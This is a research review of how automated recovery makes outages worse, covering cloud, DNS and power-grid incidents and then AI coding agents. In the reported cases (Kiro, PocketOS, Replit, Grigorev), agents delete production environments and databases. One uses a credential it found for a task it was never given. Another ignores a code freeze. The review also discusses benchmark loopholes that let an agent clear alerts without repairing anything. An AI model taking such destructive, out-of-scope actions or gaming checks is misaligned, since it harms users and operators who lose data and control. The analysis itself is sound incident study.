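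During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command that was supposed to assess spare capacity on the backbone. A bug in the tool that checks such commands let it through, and it disconnected the whole backbone. Every DNS location then failed its test and withdrew its routes. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could reach them. A contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, pointed out that withdrawing routes makes sense for a single node but much less sense when the entire fleet does it.

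Facebook couldn't have prevented this just by copying Route 53's rule, because that rule applies to the health-check results of a whole group. Each Facebook location checked only its own health, and the backbone that linked it to the others was down.

The withdrawal did little immediate harm to users, because with the backbone down, the apps could not have fetched anything from the data centres even if DNS had worked. But it hampered the engineers, because many of the internal tools they use to investigate outages need DNS. Their normal and backup network access had both failed, so Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook doesn't say how much of the delay came from the lost tools. The engineers would have had to travel anyway, so the DNS rule probably accounts for only part of the delay.

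Once the backbone was back, the engineers raised the load gradually and avoided a surge like the one that later hit Google's database. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems and overwhelmed caches. Facebook had practised for this in drills that take an entire data centre or region offline, and there was no further system-wide failure.

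Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* confirms, from outside Facebook's network, that Facebook's domain names stopped resolving and its IP addresses became unreachable. Facebook is the only source for what happened inside the network. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the faulty checking tool, a company spokesman said Facebook had nothing to share beyond its blog post.

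### A missing value read as an instruction

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Staff removed prefixes by hand when customers wanted them removed, until February 2026, when the company introduced a program that regularly looked for prefixes awaiting deletion and removed them.

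*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains how that program came to delete prefixes still in use. The program requested a list from Cloudflare's address system with the label "pending_delete", but gave the label no value. The address system returned the deletion list only if the label had a value, so it ignored the empty label and returned every prefix, and the program began to delete them all. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) suggests a misunderstanding about how to pass the label. Cloudflare had successfully tested the steps a customer would take, but not the case where the program changed customers' data by itself.

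The deletions began at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare's engineers learned of the problem at 18:13, when one of the company's own websites failed, and one of them stopped the program at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the 4,306 that customers had brought. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours, so the engineers had time to step in before most customers lost service.

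Repairs lasted until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the incident at 6 hours and 7 minutes, although the time from the first withdrawal to the last repair in their timeline is an hour less. About 300 prefixes took the longest to restore, because the program had also deleted the settings that connect them to Cloudflare's services. At 19:19 Cloudflare told customers they could restore their prefixes themselves. Laravel (2026), which hosts web applications, tried this at about 19:40 and found the option locked. Its service was down for about 3 hours and 15 minutes.

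The program was doing routine maintenance rather than responding to a fault, so the outage falls outside the definition of amplification. The mistake is still relevant to repair programs, which also delete, withdraw and replace things according to lists from other software. That software is more likely to return an empty or incomplete answer during an outage, which is when repair programs use it. A rule that turns a missing value into "everything" would therefore be even more dangerous in a repair program.

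Cloudflare introduced the program as part of an effort to replace risky manual work with safer automation. Someone withdrawing prefixes by hand would probably have suspected a mistake long before reaching a thousand. The company now plans to stop withdrawals automatically when they are too fast or too broad.

### The same mistakes in power supply

Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects a faulty line and then reconnects it to check whether the fault has cleared, much like a retry. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States and caused a permanent fault. PJM, which operates the regional grid, places the event in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility. The equipment at each end of the line was set to try reconnecting it three times. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards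 for the North American grid, reports six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

The area has many data centres, which use batteries to get through short dips in voltage and generators for longer cuts. Some also count the dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until somebody reconnects them to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours, out of about 1,500 megawatts that left in all.

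The three dips within a minute all came from one broken line that automatic equipment kept reconnecting. The counters counted them as three separate problems, which would usually suggest that the grid is unreliable.

The data centres kept running, and grid operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off equipment that raises it. The switch to backup power enlarged the disturbance, although this was not amplification in the strict sense because nobody lost service. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had not expected so much demand to disappear at once.

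A larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026, when total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4%. According to PJM's preliminary account, the demand left in two waves. First, a line failed and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. (The two waves total slightly more than the net fall.) In this case, the protective response of some data centres directly set off the same response in others.

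Engineers disagree about the cause. Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM says the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong and that the real problem is a lack of coordination between the grid's equipment and the data centres'. The 2024 event supports Savalia's view, since most of the lasting loss came at the third dip, not the first. The 2026 event fits Bernabeu's view better, because almost 3,000 megawatts disconnected after what PJM describes as a single fault that its protection cleared normally.

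Google's London outage of 20 October 2026 began when a controller failed to switch a building to backup power. As Google Cloud (2026) explains, the building had two main power feeds, and engineers had disconnected feed B for repairs. At 06:53 local time, an underground cable fault cut off feed A. The controller should then have started the generators. But its sensor for feed B was on the utility's side of the open switch, where there was still voltage, so the controller registered a healthy supply and did nothing. A backup controller ran the same logic and failed in the same way.

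Staff tried to transfer the building's load remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same reading. They then started moving the load to a standby supply, but the batteries ran out first. Computers in the building lost power at 07:00, and the standby supply took over at 07:54.

Software also moved work from the failed zone to the two neighbouring zones, which had power but too little spare capacity, so users there got delays and errors. Google lists this surge as one of two main causes of harm outside the building, along with control-plane software that depended on the failed zone. The controller's failure was a recovery that did not work, which the definition of amplification excludes. The errors from the surge fit the definition better, but the same failover brought back many databases that would otherwise have stayed down, so its net effect is unclear.

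### Signals, inferences and actions

In nearly all of these incidents the reading was accurate. Slack's processors really were less busy, and Facebook's DNS servers could not reach the data centres, so more precise sensors would have helped little. The programs needed a second piece of information, such as how many other machines had failed the same test or whether the switch on feed B was open. Slack's autoscaler had such information because it also measured the threads, but it still removed servers when processor use fell.

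| Incident | Signal | Wrong inference | Action | What people did to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, January 2021 | Low processor use | Few users need the service | Removed web servers | Disabled removals and repaired the provisioning program |
| AWS, April 2011 | No contact with replicas | The replicas have failed | Searched for space to make new copies | Blocked the searches and added storage |
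| AWS, December 2021 | Slow or failed connections | Another attempt will get through | Opened more connections | Moved or stopped heavy traffic and added equipment |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | No answer from the policy database | The database can take another request soon | Restarted copies kept asking | Slowed the restarts and used other databases |
| Facebook, October 2021 | No contact with data centres | The fault is local and other locations still work | Withdrew DNS routes | Restored the backbone on site |
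| Cloudflare, February 2026 (maintenance) | A list requested with an empty label | Every prefix on the list awaits deletion | Withdrew about 1,100 prefixes | Stopped the program and restored the prefixes |
| Virginia, July 2024 | Three voltage dips within a minute | The grid is unreliable | Switched to backup power and stayed there | Reconnected the data centres by hand |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | Voltage on a disconnected feed | The building has a working supply | Left the generators off and blocked a transfer | Moved the building to a standby supply |

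## Incident reports: AI agents with authority over live systems

The programs in the outages described so far followed fixed rules. Since 2025, several AI agents with access to live systems have also deleted things that people were using. Most of these were coding agents, which write programs and run commands for a developer. A coding agent acts as a repair agent when it finds a fault and tries to fix it, even though it isn't sold as automated recovery.

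### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the whole set-up in which a program runs. A 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. AWS confirmed to Reuters that there was an outage. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in a region in mainland China.

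Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It says an employee's role (the permissions attached to an account) was misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but that the employee had broader permissions than expected. The company called the involvement of AI a coincidence.

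The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Amazon's reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. An employee with the same permissions could have done it, but Gizmodo points out that no employee did. The comparison with other developer tools is weaker still, because an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step into it, whereas Kiro apparently came up with the step itself.

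The permissions that Amazon blames are easier to fix than the agent's behavior, because an administrator can control what a language model is able to delete, but nobody can guarantee what it will choose. The company has since required peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use), and TechTarget also treats the case as one of missing review. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage needed both the permissions and the agent's choice, so the agent's choice was not a "coincidence".

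Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, set a goal of 80% weekly use among its own staff. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Gizmodo reports that some Amazon engineers would rather use competitors' tools. AWS has an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

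The evidence that Kiro was repairing something is one remark by a senior AWS employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*: "The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention." The employee was talking about two outages together, and nobody has said publicly what the issue was. If Cost Explorer was working before the deletion, nearly all of the 13 hours were amplification. If it was already down, Kiro may only have made the outage longer. Kiro requires approval by default, so a person could have prevented the deletion, but it isn't clear whether whoever was using Kiro approved the command or had set it to run without approval.

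Neither side has described the second outage in enough detail to classify it. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false," and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

The best-documented case is that of PocketOS, a small company that makes software that car rental businesses run on. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026.

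The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. Notebookcheck reports that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a program's data, at the hosting company Railway. To do that it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one on the user's machine. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on domain names, but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume the agent deleted held the production data.

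Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's system accepted the request as it would have from any script with a valid token. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's dashboard, the page that people use, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee answered that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

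PocketOS was offline for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in a public list of AI incidents, still records "significant data loss", but this is out of date. Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, whether a person or software requests it.

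This is a clear case of amplification. A credential mismatch in a test system does not affect customers, so the attempt to repair it caused the entire outage.

No one could have stepped in during those nine seconds, but Cloudflare's engineers stopped their program in February 2026 with most of the address blocks untouched. The PocketOS agent did its damage sooner because one request covered the whole database, which left no partial stage for anyone to notice. It made decisions no faster than Cloudflare's program did.

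"User error" explains less of what happened at PocketOS than at Amazon. An Amazon employee had let Kiro work with overly broad permissions, but nobody at PocketOS had given the agent that token for that task. A token limited to domain names would still have prevented the incident.

An earlier case shows how hard it can be to learn what an agent was trying to do. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells programming tools, wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reports. The user, Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes, but the freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked at empty query results. That explanation, if accurate, would mean the agent was reacting to an apparent fault, but it is poor evidence that a repair was under way, because a language model can write a plausible explanation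 whether or not it matches what led to the command.

### Advice that a person followed

Amazon's shopping site had several outages within a week in March 2026. In one of them, more than 22,000 users reported trouble, and customers couldn't check out or see prices (Fortune, 2026). Amazon blamed a software deployment at the time. The Financial Times then reported that an internal document described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting at which staff were to discuss the document (cited in Fortune, 2026).

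Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's denial covers one week, while the document described a trend over several months, so both could be true. The reference may have been deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

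Amazon also says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to square with its own description. The newsletter Last Week in AWS made fun of the distinction. There is something to it, though. The tool changed nothing on the live site, and an engineer who read the same wiki page directly might have made the same mistake. (He or she might also have noticed that the page was old.)

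The engineer could have refused the tool's advice, and Amazon hasn't said that the engineer was repairing anything, so the incident doesn't show an agent amplifying a failure. Having a person decide didn't help because the engineer evidently had no better information than the tool. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeats a figure of 6.3 million lost orders for 5 March, but no one can say how much harm the bad advice caused, because Amazon hasn't identified which of the outages involved it.

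### Grigorev's course platform

Alexey Grigorev's case lies between advice and action. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and machine learning, and on 26 February 2026 an agent deleted the system that stored two and a half years of students' work. He told the story in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

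Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website with Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description, and it records the resources it manages in a *state file*. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With no record of the existing equipment, Terraform planned to create about a hundred items when he expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, so the agent was already creating them when he noticed and stopped it. He then told it to delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone.

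While the agent was working, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the real Terraform state file. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder, so the state file Terraform was using now listed the production system. Some duplicates were hard to remove one at a time, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the nightly backups. AWS had kept a copy that he couldn't see, and restoring it took 24 hours.

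Fortune (2026) identifies a small set-up mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake led to the duplicates, which harmed nobody, but cleaning them up caused the loss. This is also amplification, because leaving the duplicates in place would have cost Grigorev a little money and would not have affected his students.

He could have stopped it, as he had stopped the agent about an hour earlier, and he doesn't blame Claude. But he says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production record into that folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. What the command would do had changed since he last looked, and his approval would have been a better safeguard if the agent had first shown him a list of what it would remove. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

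### Has an agent made things worse round after round?

No public report appears to show an AI agent enlarging a failure over several rounds, as Facebook's clients did in 2010 with their repeated queries. Grigorev's incident comes closest. The agent created the duplicates, removed some of them one by one, and then destroyed everything, each time responding to the result of the previous step. But users lost nothing until the last step, and Grigorev took part throughout, so the losses didn't build up through a loop.

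Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make matters worse while trying to fix it. He gives no data for this, and the PocketOS deletion was a single request.

Two customers have complained about Railway's built-in agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults. In the thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, one of them, johanstivenrengifo, says that the agent was asked to analyse a connection error and deleted the database, including about 400 MB of backups, then set up an empty one. Railway says it holds this agent's destructive changes for the user to review, so either the safeguard failed or the user approved the change without realising what it did. Nobody from Railway replied in the thread, and the customer's account is the only one.

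The other complaint looks weaker after Railway's reply. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) reported losing 433 MiB of data during the recovery from a Railway outage in May 2026. Railway staff found the data still on the original volume and said the outage had damaged the database's log, which stopped the database from starting. The agent may also have attached an empty volume, but the database would have been down anyway.

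A story about a repair agent that restarts or scales up a service until it collapses should count as an incident only if it identifies the service that failed and the date. This excludes invented examples like DZone's and forecasts like Hochstein's.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such loops don't happen. The PocketOS and Grigorev cases are public because the owners chose to write about them, and the Kiro case because employees spoke to a newspaper. A missing database is also easy to notice and to trace to a particular command. If an agent restarted a service five times and extended an outage from 20 minutes to 40, it would look like an ordinary slow recovery to anyone without the full log of the agent's commands.

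## Surveys and field studies: how often automated recovery harms and helps

Researchers have tried to estimate how often automated recovery does harm by collecting many outages and sorting them by cause, because reports of single outages can't show how common the harm is.

### Three collections of outages

Guo and colleagues based their claim that recovery commonly makes failures worse on the smallest collection. They cite eight outages from September 2009 to December 2012, but don't explain how they chose them or how many others they examined. In one, the Skype outage of December 2010, a bug crashed a fifth of all Skype clients. The crashes took out 25% to 30% of the "supernodes", users' computers that acted as directories for everyone else. When the crashed clients restarted, they all connected to the remaining supernodes. These became overloaded and shut down to protect the computers they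 ran on, and each shutdown left more clients for the others to serve.

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected outages more systematically. They chose 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and parts of Amazon's cloud, and searched the web for outages of each one in every month from 2009 to 2015. They read the first 30 results of each search and found 1,247 news stories and company reports about 597 outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage, and they labelled it with any causes the reports gave.

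The reports gave no cause for 355 of the outages. Among the other 242, the most common labels were upgrades (54 outages), network failures (52) and software bugs (51). Traffic overload came fifth with 31, about 13% of the outages with a known cause. (The paper's own figure of 9% is a share of all the labels, and some outages have several.)

Gunawi and colleagues treat flawed recovery as one of four sources of overload, along with surges of users, new code and misconfiguration. They don't count such cases separately, but they describe seven. In one, from March 2015, a Google load balancer turned on its automatic attack protection and sent part of the heavy traffic to a CAPTCHA. This caused more clients to retry, which made the overload worse.

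Seven outages are about 3% of those with a known cause. The true number is probably higher, because the seven are only examples. Flawed recovery could have been involved in about 1% to over 60% of all the outages, depending on how many of the 355 unexplained ones also involved it.

The count also depends on which event in a chain the researchers label. Guo and colleagues use the Gmail outage of September 2009 as a leading example of harmful recovery, but Gunawi and colleagues list it under code upgrades because an upgrade had added the extra load.

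Gunawi and colleagues also found some indirect evidence that automation helps. Only 14 outages were labeled as human error, a much smaller share than researchers had reported 15 years earlier. Automation may have removed many opportunities for manual mistakes, although the paper also describes an upgrade script that reinstalled machines holding live data. The comparison is loose because news stories often don't mention whether somebody typed a wrong command.

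Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and found 22 at 11 organisations. Four were at AWS: the storage disruption of April 2011, the SimpleDB failure of 2014, the DynamoDB failure of 2015 and the internal network overload of December 2021. AWS had 15 major outages in about a decade, so at least 27% of them were metastable.

Retries sustained all four AWS failures and 12 of the 21 failures in the researchers' main table. Retrying is a form of automated recovery, so automated responses prolonged at least 27% of the major AWS outages. This is the closest the three collections come to a rate, but it rests on few cases, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement where reports left out details. The October 2025 outage, when retries kept AWS's lease manager overloaded, would add a fifth case, but updating the percentage would also require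 a count of AWS's other major outages since 2021.

The three collections overlap, so they don't confirm one another as much as they seem to. All three include the April 2011 disruption, and four of the seven examples from Gunawi and colleagues are among the eight outages that Guo and colleagues cite. Metastable failures are also more likely than most to become public, because they last longer. In Huang and colleagues' collection, they most often lasted four to ten hours.

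### Testing Hochstein's conjecture

Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, lists subsystems built for reliability among the risks he considers fundamentally unavoidable. He expects them to keep contributing to incidents at least until the end of his career, because making a system more reliable often makes it more complex, and the added parts can interact with the rest in unexpected ways. He gave the same reason in an interview with InfoQ.

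Similar failures still occur, although companies have had many years to learn from the early cases. Gunawi and colleagues found overload outages in every year from 2009 to 2015, and the collected metastable failures at AWS date from 2011 to 2021. The AWS outage of 2025 and the Microsoft outage of 2026 fit the same pattern.

Hochstein's 2017 conjecture was stronger because it was about *most* major incidents at reliable systems. Four of 15 AWS outages is well short of most, but Huang and colleagues counted only metastable failures. Their count would exclude harmful failovers that left no loop behind and mistaken manual repairs, both of which the conjecture covers.

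The figures from Gunawi and colleagues fall even further short, but they don't refute the conjecture either. Their labels record causes, but a subsystem can be involved in an incident without causing it. The conjecture also applies only above a certain level of reliability, and 25 of the 32 services were available less than 99.9% of the time in an average year.

A fair test would need a stricter definition of "involve". Load balancers, replicas and health checks make up a large part of any big service, so many incidents would involve one of them even if they were no more dangerous than other software. Researchers would have to compare how often these subsystems contribute to incidents with their share of the system.

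The rate of harm also depends on what counts as a reliability subsystem. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* applies Hochstein's argument to software that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. Cloudflare built the software to protect customers from malicious bots, but it ended up hurting those customers. The case supports the general point about protective software, but it shouldn't count towards a rate of harm from automated recovery because the software wasn't repairing anything.

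### AI systems that find the cause of a fault

Companies that use AI in their operations have published figures on how much it helps, mostly with diagnosis. Engineers still decide on the repair.

*KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, whose service is made up of more than 200,000 small programs that call one another. When requests to one program start to fail, KRCA follows the chain of calls towards the likely source. Language-model agents then check the evidence and send engineers a report.

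Between October 2025 and March 2026, KRCA correctly identified both the faulty program and the type of fault in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. The average time to find a cause fell from about 52 to 11.8 minutes. In one incident, a crash in a storage program spread through three layers of other programs and reached the recommendation service. Engineers had the diagnosis in about 5 minutes, whereas similar failures used to take about 30. Kuaishou estimates that the faster diagnosis saved more than $130,000 in sales.

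A drop this large is probably mostly real, but its exact size is uncertain. The 52-minute figure is an average for failures from 2024 to October 2025, so the comparison is between two periods rather than between similar failures with and without KRCA. The mix of failures may have changed, or engineers may have gained other tools.

The accuracy figure may be slightly too high, because the engineers who later established the true cause had presumably read KRCA's report, which could have influenced them. In a separate test on 300 past failures, KRCA's first answer gave the right type of fault 79% of the time, so it got both the program and the type right at most 79% of the time.

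KRCA was wrong in 18% of the emergency incidents, or about 87 of them. In some, a program along the chain lacked the measurements KRCA needed, so the search stopped too early. In others, several services failed at once and KRCA couldn't separate the cause from its effects.

Jiang and colleagues didn't measure the harm from these wrong diagnoses, such as the time engineers spent investigating the wrong program. If KRCA had made repairs itself, it would have acted on a wrong diagnosis about once every two days. Some of those repairs would have happened during cascading failures, when an unnecessary restart or failover is most likely to spread the damage.

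Two other systems have similar records. *KPIRoot+* (2025) describes one, which finds the source of a fault in a company's network services by comparing performance measurements. The other is XiHe, whose results come second-hand from Balasubramanian's survey, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). The survey covered 1,794 studies, relying on their abstracts and using a language model to help classify them.

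| System | Time in use | Where or how much the company used it | Time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRCA | 6 months | 483 emergency incidents | From 52 to 11.8 minutes (down 77.3%) |
| KPIRoot+ | More than 10 months | 18 critical network services | From 30 to 5 minutes (down 83%) |
| XiHe | 12 months | Over 3,000 incidents | Down 25.8% |

All of these figures measure speed, and none gives a rate of harmful actions. An average can also hide harm. If a system saves 30 minutes in each of nine incidents and adds two hours to the tenth, the average incident is still 15 minutes shorter.

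Balasubramanian's survey puts agent-induced errors at 7.1% for another system, DualLane. This figure is closer to a measure of harm, but an agent's error harms users only if nothing catches it first. Balasubramanian also warns that every report of an agent operating a production cloud comes from the company that built the agent, and that nobody has independently repeated the results. Companies would have little reason to publish results showing that their agents made outages longer.

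Al Hasan and Biswas counted 547 confirmed safety failures in 16,586 reported issues with coding agents, according to Balasubramanian. They rated 326 of these as high or critical severity, and over 65% happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up. This suggests that the PocketOS and Grigorev cases weren't isolated. But the data don't show that repair is riskier than other work, because agents may spend most of their time on those tasks. They also don't give a failure rate per task, because users who have no trouble have no reason to report an issue.

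### The missing denominator

The rate of harm is the share of automated recoveries that cause harm. It is hard to calculate from outage reports, because they include some of the harmful recoveries but very few of all the recoveries that take place.

The AWS count alone can't show how often automated recovery does harm, because it leaves out the total number of recoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that AWS's software made 1,000 separate recoveries in the decade and four prolonged a major outage. The harm rate would be 1 in 250, but if the software had made a million recoveries, it would be 1 in 250,000. An outside researcher would find the same four outages among the same 15 in either case.

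The count of harmful recoveries is also incomplete. Short outages often go unreported, as Gunawi and colleagues acknowledge, so a retry storm that turned a two-minute fault into a ten-minute one would probably not appear in any of the collections.

No public body supplies the missing data. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that safety agencies investigate cars, but cloud services have no standard evaluation of their reliability.

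Even the company may not notice a successful recovery. Guo and colleagues describe a Google cluster built to survive the failure of two servers. One server could never join because somebody had misspelled its name in a settings file. The service worked normally without it but could survive only one more failure. Guo and colleagues recommend checking whether each fault that software has recovered from is already known, since hidden faults like this tend to surface during a crisis.

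That kind of check would also produce the data needed to calculate a harm rate. A company would log every automated action, including the successful ones, with the reading that prompted it and the number of user requests that succeeded each minute before and after. It would also note when an engineer reversed the action. For an AI system that only gives advice, the company would record whether the engineer followed the advice and how much time the engineer lost to a wrong answer.

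Measuring rare harm requires records of many recoveries. If a company records *n* independent recoveries and none does harm, it can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such recoveries. A thousand restarts during one network fault aren't independent, so they count as closer to one recovery than to a thousand.

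The log still wouldn't show what would have happened if the software had done nothing. For small repairs, the company could have the software wait an extra minute before acting in a random 1% of cases, then compare the number of failed requests. No company would want to try this in a major outage, which is when automation is most likely to do harm. Evidence about major outages would have to come from drills, or from detailed records of times when engineers switched automation off, as AWS did with its load balancers in October 2025.

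Finally, the company would have to weigh each recovery by its effect on users. Suppose 9,999 repairs each spare 1,000 users ten minutes of downtime, saving about 100 million user-minutes in total. The next repair causes a day-long outage for a million users, who lose 1.44 billion user-minutes. Users would then have lost about 14 times as much time as they gained, even though only 1 repair in 10,000 did harm.

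## Experiments: AI agents repairing systems with injected faults

Outage reports leave out nearly all successful repairs, but researchers can count every attempt in a laboratory. They cause each fault themselves, let an agent try to repair it, and reset the system before the next trial. Most of these experiments measure how often the agent succeeds. The few that measure how often it does damage define damage in different ways.

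### How a test works

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes 90 such tests. In a typical test, a program starts a small application on Kubernetes, such as a model social network, and sends it artificial traffic. The program then breaks something, for example by giving one of the application's services the wrong network port. The agent can read the application's *telemetry*, the data it records about its own operation. This includes measurements such as processor use, logs of events, and traces that follow each request from program to program. The agent can also run Kubernetes commands to restart programs, change their settings or delete them.

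The agent has 30 minutes. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. The model's grades matched an expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. When the agent declares the repair finished, a separate checker tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

Two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, work in much the same way. Only 13 of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks require a repair. In the rest, the agent has to determine whether there is a fault, where it is or what caused it. ITBench has 18 repair problems. Clark and colleagues point out that in both benchmarks the programs that inject the faults run where an agent can find them and switch them off. In 8 of the 18 ITBench problems, a simple loop that restarts programs clears the alert without fixing the defect.

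### What the agents score

Newer models have scored higher on the older tests. AIOpsLab's own agent repaired 6 of the 13 faults with GPT-4o (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *STRATUS*) and 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AOI*).

Clark and colleagues copied 34 problems from the two older collections and added 56. Thirteen of the new problems involve kinds of failure the older collections lack, including disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. The researchers tested two coding agents and STRATUS, a repair agent that several of them had helped build, and ran each problem three times.

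| Agent and model | Repaired, 34 older problems | Repaired, 13 new kinds of failure | Diagnosis and repair both right, all 90 | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 74.4% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 41.0% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% | 12.8% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

For the last column, the researchers added brief, minor disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself. Real services have such disturbances all the time, so this column is probably the most realistic. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and agents using them would probably do better.

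Agents often repair a fault they have misunderstood. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, and sometimes it matched the symptom to a familiar remedy. On AIOpsLab, Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly repaired 10 of 13 faults but found the cause in only 2 of 13 tasks. Repairing a fault without finding its cause restores service but can leave a defect that leads to another outage.

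Clark and colleagues recorded success, time and the amount of text the models processed, but not how often an agent damaged something that had been working.

### STRATUS: undoing a failed repair

Chen and colleagues see the risk that agents will make failures worse as a main barrier to letting them run live systems, and they designed STRATUS to reduce it. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and gives it a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is higher afterwards, a separate program reverses the changes, starting with the last. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

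Chen and colleagues prove from these rules that severity never ends up above its starting level. Every attempt either leaves severity no higher or is undone. The proof assumes that the undo restores the old state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time.

The guarantee covers only the state after each attempt, so users can get worse service while an attempt is under way. In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15.

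Restoring a system's exact earlier state is also hardest during a self-sustaining overload. An undo can restore a setting, but it can't refill a cache the repair emptied or recall retries that clients have already sent. A failed repair could therefore trigger an overload that continues even after all the original settings are restored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when applications hold their own state or interact with outside systems.

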